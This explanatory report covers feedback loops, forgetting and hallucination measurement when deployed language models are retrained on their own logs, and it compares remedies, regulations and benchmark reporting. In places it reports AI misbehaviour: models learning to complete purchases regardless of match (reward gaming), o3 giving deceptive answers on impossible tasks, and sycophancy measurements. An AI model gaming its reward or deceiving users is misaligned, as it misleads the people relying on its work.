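When a developer retrains a deployed model repeatedly, each round after the first uses logs from a model that earlier rounds have changed. A mistake in one round can therefore spoil the data for the next.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, and a judge accepts 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures as examples for the next round of training. If the model fails 100 tasks, the judge accepts 720 successes and 20 failures, so under 3% of the examples are wrong. If the model gets worse and fails 500, the same judge accepts 400 successes and 100 failures, so 20% are wrong. If it fails 800, half are wrong. The share of wrong examples rises as the model gets worse, even though the judge's error rates stay the same, and training on these examples can make the model worse still. A developer who tests the judge only on a good model's attempts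 will therefore underestimate the share of wrong examples it would accept from a worse model.

### A year of nightly training

Kongsilp let this process run for up to a year, in 127 runs with simulated users. The models were very small versions of Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Nightly training changed only an adapter and replayed the 150 most recent examples. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The score, out of 100, is the average quality of the match on 50 test requests.

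The runs used five kinds of judge. One had access to the true outcome, which a real developer usually lacks. Another read the user's stated verdict without error. Two were the model itself assessing its own attempts, one with the user's words and one without. The last was a separate, frozen model that received the request and the user's reaction but not the retrained model's work. The table shows average scores from the first experiment, which did not include the frozen judge.

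| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 62 | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | not given | 42 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| No training | not given | 14 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly, then lost most of the gain and didn't recover it with more time. In five year-long runs with the user's words, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A single run judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 onwards. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including one that froze old adapters and added a new one every two days, but all four had fallen well below their peaks by day 14.

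The difference may not be due only to the choice of judge, because the runs also differed in retries. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and a successful retry also produced a preference pair. Before training, the models bought something on only 19% of the test tasks. With the true outcome as judge, they bought something on 99% by day 14, but the products matched the requests no better, so the models had mostly learned to finish a purchase. In the runs that collapsed, they had almost stopped buying.

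### Polite thanks for failed work

The frozen judge did fairly well while the simulated users reacted plainly. Its runs averaged 40 on day 14, after no more than seven lessons each. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, so that some gave up politely, and retrained the judge on a wider range of reactions. Three of the next five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after one night. In one typical case, a user asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave that reaction its top score.

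A further version checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result before scoring it. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one polite give-up on the first night.

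By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs judged by the true outcome. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, but Kongsilp did not test it separately. Giving a model two lessons a day chosen by the true outcome would show whether the shortage alone causes the decline.

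The results were worse when users couldn't see whether the model had succeeded. In τ²-bench, a test of customer service agents, success depends on a database that the simulated customer never sees. The judge correctly recognized the customers' thanks, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

Correct lessons also caused problems here. When lessons were judged by the true outcome, the larger model's score fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This is only weak evidence that training mostly on successes from one area narrows a model's skills, because there were only three runs of each kind and none without training.

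Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. The rank correlation (ρ) was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a frozen judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, twelve ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never learned anything.

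None of these tasks was a factual question, so the rates may not carry over to factual questions. The customer service tasks are still the closer parallel, because a user who believed a false birthday could thank the chatbot just as sincerely. Even if the system correctly interpreted the thanks, the false date would go into the next round of training.

### How learning new facts causes errors

Training can cause errors even when checking every answer against a source has kept false dates out of the data. A network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it could do before, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A model that forgets a fact may show no sign of doubt when it gives a wrong answer to a question it used to get right.

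Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained Google's PaLM 2-S on questions with correct answers and varied how many of the answers it already knew. A fact counted as unknown if the model failed to produce it in all 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts slowly, and as it did so, it got worse at questions about other facts. A simple formula fits the results well:

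accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the training examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples, and 36.4% once it has learned the unknown ones too. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training set.

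Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. Removing those facts from the training data also worked. Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, this cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions and right answers from 43% to about 36%, a net gain at any error penalty (λ) above about 0.2.

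Among training sets limited to one kind of fact, the most useful contained facts that the model got right with some prompts but not others. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right and 37.5% for unknown ones. This favours using a deployment log to teach the right answers to questions that the model sometimes answers correctly when asked again.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer open models and looked for the cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on known facts left out of the training set. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

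To find out whether accuracy fell because of the number of new facts or their similarity to old ones, the researchers taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. A million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while the same number about places with codes lowered it by at most 4 points. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real city names in the model's internal representations.

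Their mathematical account treats the model as a memory that stores each answer under a *key*, its internal representation of the subject. Learning a new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The risk to an old fact therefore grows with

M · (average squared overlap)

where M is the number of new facts. Doubling the overlap has the same effect as quadrupling the number of facts. Corrections from a deployment log are about real people and places, so they probably behave more like Bergadena than like the codes.

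Facts a model knows only partly are at greater risk. In the same experiment, accuracy on facts the model could recall with only some prompts fell from about 64% to 43%. Many such facts would lie near the threshold for answering, so a retrained model may start guessing on questions it was right to answer before.

### Outdated estimates of what the model knows

Retraining can also make a model worse at judging what it knows. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on trivia. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the training questions but fell from 67% to 55% on other trivia questions. They also asked the model whether it could answer each question, and scored how well its replies separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. On the other trivia questions, this ranking score fell from 0.69 to 0.52, barely better than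 chance.

The damage was sometimes smaller. In a comparison of seven models, learning new facts lowered the ranking score in six, by between 0.02 and 0.22. Then training the models to judge which questions they could answer raised the score above its original level in all seven and kept most of the gain in accuracy. A developer should therefore finish changing what a model knows before training its confidence or setting its threshold.

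Abstention can disappear in the same way. *SEAT* (2025) describes models that abstained when asked about records they had never seen, but made up details about those records after being fine-tuned on different ones. So if a hospital fine-tuned a model on facts about some of its patients, the model could start making confident errors about the others.

### Comparing the remedies

Kaplan and colleagues tested several ways of protecting old facts. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

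| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Adapter only | 95% | 83% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

An adapter helped a little to protect old facts. Training only the attention layers, which carry information between words, protected them because it stopped the model from learning new ones. This method would suit a developer who wants to change a model's format or tone but not its knowledge.

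*Self-distillation* came closest to achieving both aims. The developer briefly trains the model on facts it already knows, so that it learns the format of the task, and freezes a copy. Training then continues on known and new facts together, with this loss:

ordinary loss + w · KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)

The added term penalises the model for moving away from the copy's probabilities on the training examples, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is similar to the KL anchor used in reinforcement learning. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much worse, probably because a small change in weights can have a large effect on some answers. On ordinary instruction data, self-distillation limited the loss of old facts to 1.7 points, compared with 7.4 for ordinary fine-tuning.

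*Replay* mixes material from earlier rounds into the new training data. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight tasks in turn. Without replay, Qwen2.5-7B's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. Adding old examples equal to 1% of the new data reduced the drop to 4.3 points, and replacing the old reference answers with the model's own best answers reduced it to 2.3.

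One version selected the answers the model was most confident in. It needed no answer key and worked about as well on these tasks. It would be a poor choice for factual retraining, because it could preserve the confident errors that the developer wants to remove. The developer should replay only verified answers and balance them across subjects to avoid the kind of narrowing that Kongsilp observed.

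Training a model on its own responses may protect its old skills because this changes the model less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science and the use of software tools. At the same level of success on a new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses had a similar benefit, so penalising wrong responses wasn't essential.

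The best predictor of forgetting was how far the trained model had moved from the original on the new task's prompts, measured by KL divergence. In the language models, this accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. Developers can use it as a warning sign without listing everything the model could do before, though its link to forgetting is untested in the largest models. Reinforcement learning can't easily teach a model a fact it doesn't know, such as someone's birthday, because it rewards only answers that the model produces.

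Another form of self-distillation is meant to add knowledge while training the model on its own responses. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the model receives a correct example with each question. The model being trained receives only the question, and learns to match the copy's probabilities as it writes its own response. One model trained this way learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

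The method also worked for facts about natural disasters in 2025 that were new to the model. The model answered 89% of direct questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the figures were 98% and 80%. Training took about four times as long. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because it was too weak to learn much from the examples.

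*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method over a longer sequence, training models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Self-distillation produced larger early gains than GRPO, but the self-distilled model then lost almost all its improvement in mathematics and fell from 49% to 10% on tool use, below its level before training. In a version where the teaching copy followed the trained model more quickly, the model collapsed completely. The GRPO model ended above its starting level in every area. The methods and tasks differ from those in the more favourable study, but the result is a good reason not to rely on self-distillation alone over many rounds.

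*Retrieval* avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. The developer puts the corrected fact in a document collection, and the model looks it up when someone asks. In the disaster experiment, a model that always received the right article answered 91% of direct questions entirely correctly, slightly more than with self-distillation. Real searches sometimes fail to find the right article, so 91% is close to a best case. Retrieval is still the natural choice for facts that change, such as a company's chief executive, because an editor can correct or delete an entry without retraining the model.

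Special memory layers are a middle option that confines each update to a small part of the model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that a model taught single facts this way learned more and forgot much less than with adapters or full fine-tuning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models and also reports little forgetting. A company that rents a model can't make this change itself, though it can usually add retrieval.

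For most deployment errors, the developer should put the missing fact in a document collection and train the model when to search, answer or abstain. Training a fact into the model's weights is more reasonable when the model already partly knows it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) supports adjusting training to how well the model knows each fact. Weighting examples this way kept accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and made the model better at admitting ignorance.

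### Testing, releasing and rolling back

Even a good method can fail in a particular round, so the developer needs to detect damage before the new model starts producing training data. The release tests should stay fixed between rounds and include facts the model already knows, recently corrected errors, questions it should decline, and skills absent from the new training data. In Kongsilp's experiments, telecom scores fell in all six runs judged by the true outcome, although none of the lessons concerned telecom.

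The developer should compare each new version with the best earlier one as well as its immediate predecessor. If each monthly release is allowed to lose one percentage point against the last, twelve releases could all pass and together lose twelve points. The developer should refit the confidence threshold before these tests, because the effects of an outdated threshold could be mistaken for a loss of knowledge.

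A version that passes can go to a small, random share of users while the rest keep the old one. Reviewers should check random samples of answers from both groups, because user ratings can be misleading. For example, trial users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. Some errors, such as a wrong promise of a refund, take weeks to appear, so the developer should keep a small group on the old version after the wider release.

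To roll back, the developer needs the old weights together with the threshold, instructions and document collection used with them. Adapters make this easier, and UNO's separate adapters would let a developer remove one faulty group of lessons without losing the others.

The developer must also remove the faulty lessons from the training data. In Kongsilp's 60-day experiment, the collapsed run kept replaying its bad lessons and stayed at 0 until the end. Restoring last month's weights but keeping this month's lessons could cause the same failure at the next retraining. Such errors are easier to undo if every round starts from the same original model and trains it on all the verified examples collected so far, though the training set then grows with each round.

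### Rules on retraining

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The high-risk category includes some systems used in hiring, credit and medicine, but training on logs doesn't by itself make a general chatbot high-risk. It is unclear whether "continue to learn" covers a model that stays fixed until the developer replaces it with a retrained version.

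Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. When Article 15(4) starts to apply to a particular system depends on the final form of that amendment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes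 that the provider planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

Planned retraining fits this system well, but nightly updates based on whatever users said would be much harder to describe in advance. A plan for a medical chatbot could state which verified errors may enter the training data, how many known facts the new version may lose, and what result would trigger a rollback. Developers of ordinary chatbots don't file such a plan with the FDA, but they could still set these limits before they see how a retrained model performs, when they have less reason to excuse a poor result.

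## Measuring whether confident errors have fallen

A developer who wants to hold a retrained model to a limit on errors has to decide how to count them. Let R be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and W the share it answers wrongly, so it abstains on the remaining 1 − R − W. The table gives four measures of the SimpleQA results of two OpenAI models from 2025, with the penalised score at two values of λ.

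| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | W | 40% | 26% |
| Error rate among answers given | W/(R + W) | 42% | 54% |
| Share of non-correct responses that are wrong | W/(1 − R) | 89% | 33% |
| Penalised score per 100 questions, λ = 1 | 100(R − W) | 15 | −4 |
| Penalised score per 100 questions, λ = 3 | 100(R − 3W) | −65 | −56 |

The smaller model gives fewer wrong answers in total, but an answer from the larger model is more likely to be right. The larger model has the better penalised score when λ is below about 2.4, and the smaller model does when λ is above that.

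A model that declines every question makes no errors, so 0% of its non-correct responses are wrong. It gets 0 points on the penalised score, and a useful model should score higher.

The share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 790 of 1,000 questions right and 120 wrong, and declines 90. The share is 120/210, or 57%. If the model then learns the answers to ten of the questions it declined, the share rises to 120/200, or 60%, even though the model makes the same errors as before.

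### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes this last measure as the *hallucination rate*. Its researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the underlying test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) to measure how much models know and whether they abstain when they don't. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

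The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response against the true answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which sets λ at 1.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* board with 79% right and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly, is about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so each gets at most about 4% of all questions wrong. If Argon answered half the questions correctly, it would get about 2% wrong and would overtake Fable 5.2 once λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, rose above 2.9.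 LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. Its name suggests a very small model, which presumably achieves this rate by declining most questions.

A new version of a model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. In results Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for the original version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The error rate over all questions rose much less, from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Fable 5.1 gave roughly 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the two models tie at λ = 1 and Fable 5 does better at any higher penalty. The Decoder reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 5, which scored 7 points higher on the test than Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

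Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy 4 points higher. Higher accuracy means fewer non-correct responses, so Astra's error rate over all questions must have fallen by more than 40%.

Artificial Analysis combines this test with eight others in its Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. Most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues surveyed in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining, so counting the hallucination rate is a real change in incentives. But these weights can also slightly lower a model's score when it knows more. When the model in the example learns ten more answers, accuracy adds 0.10 points to its index and the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.14.

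Scores from the two versions of the test aren't directly comparable. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result. Artificial Analysis also compared 86 models' scores on public and private questions, because a model that had memorised the public ones would do better on them. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, which suggests that memorisation wasn't a problem when the new version launched in October 2026.

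### Tests on flagged conversations

General knowledge questions may not resemble the errors that a developer has been trying to fix. OpenAI's tests on user-flagged ChatGPT conversations are closer to those errors. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports the reductions in hallucinations compared with earlier models, and its announcement of GPT-5.5 Instant reports the reductions compared with GPT-5.3 Instant. Both announcements also include a test on higher-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

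| Model | Flagged conversations | Higher-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web use | 22.5% fewer | 26.8% fewer |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web use | 9.6% fewer | 19.7% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 37.3% fewer | 52.5% fewer |

These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many errors remain. A fall from 40% to 25% and a fall from 4% to 2.5% are both reductions of 37.5%.

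The figures for GPT-5.5 Instant measure the number of inaccurate claims, which may fall just because answers get shorter. If a model cuts its answers from 16 claims to 10 and still gets a tenth of them wrong, it makes 37.5% fewer inaccurate claims. OpenAI describes the new model's answers as "tighter", and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "matches the scale of the task". Some of the reduction could therefore come from shorter answers, and the number of correct claims per answer would help to show how much.

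A count of false claims also doesn't show how many of them sound confident. Suppose an old model makes 100 false claims and expresses doubt about 20, leaving 80 confident errors. If a new model makes 90 false claims but expresses doubt about only 5, it has 85 confident errors. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant used fewer caveats than its predecessor. The caveats in OpenAI's examples were mostly about safety or the user's feelings, so removing them probably didn't cancel the gain. A grader should still record expressions of doubt separately.

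OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra focuses on cybersecurity, misuse and misaligned behaviour. It gives no figure for factual errors, although OpenAI did test Astra on flagged conversations.

### Training on the same data

In its announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI presents the flagged conversations as a test. It credits user feedback with improvements in tone, relevance and conversational flow, but outsiders can't tell from this whether the flagged errors were also used for training. The company's account of GPT-4 was similarly unclear.

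OpenAI has been more specific about some other uses of deployment data. For GPT-5, it took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. It also continuously trained the router, which decides which model answers a request, on signals that included measured correctness and users switching models.

A developer who divides flagged conversations between training and testing should also use a different grader for the test. Otherwise, a model that has learned to exploit the training grader's mistakes would score higher on the test because of them.

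### The selection trap

Even with separate data, a test on the old model's errors can show a large improvement where none exists. Suppose two models each get 20% of 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A developer who tests the new model only on the 200 questions that the old one got wrong will find 40 errors, an apparent 80% reduction. But the new model also makes 160 errors on questions that the old one got right, so the error rate hasn't changed. Testing the old model only on the 200 questions that the new one got wrong would make the old model look better by the same amount, since it also makes only 40 errors on them.

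Part of the remedy is to rerun the old model on the 200 questions. If its errors vary randomly between attempts, it too will make about 40 errors, and the apparent improvement will disappear. Statisticians call this effect *regression to the mean*.

Rerunning the old model doesn't correct for selecting questions it got wrong if the two models are weak in different subjects. Suppose the old model always fails 200 history questions and the new one always fails 200 chemistry questions. On the old model's errors, the old model again gets all 200 wrong and the new model gets none wrong, although they are equally accurate overall. Selection inflates the result less when the models' errors overlap more, and if both models always failed the same 200 questions, the test would correctly show no improvement.

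It isn't clear how much selection affects OpenAI's results. If it were the main cause of the improvement, the flagged conversations should improve more than the higher-stakes prompts, but they improve less in all three comparisons. This is only weak evidence against selection as the main cause, because the two sets cover different subjects and flagged questions may be harder for every model. Users are also more likely to flag errors they can notice.

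The flagged conversations are still useful for checking whether particular errors recur. A developer that has trained a model to stop giving 3 July as Kalai's birthday should test whether the model still gives that date, but should not present the result as a fall in the general error rate.

### Fairer comparisons

To estimate the general error rate, the developer should choose questions without looking at either model's answers, for example by sampling ordinary traffic at random. Both models should answer every question with the same instructions, search tools and limits on reasoning. The table shows a made-up result for 1,000 questions.

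| | New model right | New model abstained | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 640 | 45 | 15 | 700 |
| Old model abstained | 20 | 75 | 5 | 100 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 90 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 720 | 210 | 70 | 1,000 |

Errors fell from 200 to 70. The new model corrected 60 of the old errors, abstained on 90 and made 20 new ones. At λ = 3, the total score rose from 100 to 510 points.

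Testing both models on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, because the difference depends only on questions where exactly one model erred. The old model alone erred on 150 questions and the new model alone on 20, so errors fell by 130, with a 95% interval of about 106 to 154.

A staged release that randomly assigns users to the old or new model can show how people will use the new one, which replaying old conversations can't. Detecting a small improvement takes a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%, the developer would need to check about 6,700 answers from each group.

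The two groups should run at the same time, because users may ask harder questions once they trust a model more. Suppose an old model gets 5% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong, and 10% of its questions are hard. Its error rate is 6.5%. A better model gets 4% of easy questions and 16% of hard ones wrong, but 40% of its questions are hard, so its error rate is 8.8%. A developer who compared last month's log with this month's would conclude that the better model was worse.

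OpenAI used both approaches to measure sycophancy in GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early randomised tests with real users, sycophancy in a random sample of responses fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Both results are more convincing because they agree, and the same design would work for confident errors.

### Ordinary traffic and imperfect graders

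In August 2025, OpenAI checked the GPT-5 models on ordinary ChatGPT traffic and counted the correct claims per response as well as the errors.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

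If every claim was either correct or incorrect, gpt-5-thinking made about 0.8 fewer incorrect claims per response than o3 and only 0.5 fewer correct ones. That is an improvement for any λ above about 0.6. The change from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main is less clearly an improvement, because it removed about 0.4 incorrect claims per response but also 0.9 correct ones. It is worthwhile only if λ is above about 2.4. This assumes that all the correct claims were useful to the person who asked, and some may have been padding.

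The results also depend on the grader, which was another language model. When people independently assessed the claims, they agreed with OpenAI's grader 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That supports using the grader, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the measured error rate of 4.5%.

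Suppose a grader catches a share s of the false claims and wrongly rejects a share f of the true ones. If the true error rate is e, the measured rate m is

m = s·e + f(1 − e)

and the developer can recover the true rate from

e = (m − f)/(s − f)

If the grader catches 80% of false claims (s) and wrongly flags 3% of true ones (f), a true fall in the error rate from 10% to 2% would appear as a fall from 10.7% to 4.5%, an improvement of 58% instead of 80%. The grader can also overstate the improvement if the new model's remaining errors are subtler and it catches a smaller share of them. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's verdicts for each model, including claims it accepted.

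### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

A developer can also change a result by changing details of the test. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post. The table shows the hallucination rates in successive versions of the post.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
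| 3 September, 2:23 pm | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 pm | 2.0% | 9.4% | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% |

Astra has a much lower rate than Sol in every version, so the changes don't cast doubt on the direction of the improvement. Both models' figures fell and then rose together, which suggests that OpenAI changed something about the test and then changed it back.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size could be as large as a rate of 4.2%. According to the launch post, the scores were the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Users may not choose that level, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to make a model look better than it is.

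Knowing how many questions the test had would help readers judge the difference between 4.2% and 2%. With 500 questions, the 95% intervals would be 2.8% to 6.3% and 1.1% to 3.6%, which overlap. With 5,000, they would not overlap. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told *Fortune* that Astra's system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test and left out the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wants companies to report what has changed about an assessment whenever they revise a score, which seems a reasonable minimum.

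OpenAI's 4.2% and the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model are compatible. Artificial Analysis uses difficult questions and leaves right answers out of the denominator, so its figure should be much higher than an ordinary error rate. Comparisons are informative only between results from the same test.

### Checking for over-abstention

A fall in errors may also hide a loss of useful answers. In the made-up comparison of 1,000 questions, the new model gave more right answers overall but declined 45 questions that the old one got right. So Astra's higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience is good evidence against widespread abstention, but it doesn't prove that Astra abstains only when it should.

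Forcing the new model to answer those 45 questions can show whether it was wrong to abstain. If it gets 40 right, it has become too cautious. If it gets only 10 right, the old model was probably guessing, and abstaining is the better choice at λ = 3.

Tests made up entirely of unanswerable questions show whether a model abstains when it has to, but they can't detect excessive abstention, because a model that declines everything passes them. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as using a broken tool or answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On questions about charts that the model hadn't received, deceptive responses fell from 87% for o3 to 9% for gpt-5-thinking. With broken browsing tools, they fell from 61% to 11%.

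The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. gpt-5-thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The tests with the largest gains closely resembled the training tasks, so they probably overstate how much abstention improved on other tasks. A developer who trains on deployment errors will probably see a similar gap between tasks that resemble the training data and tasks that don't.
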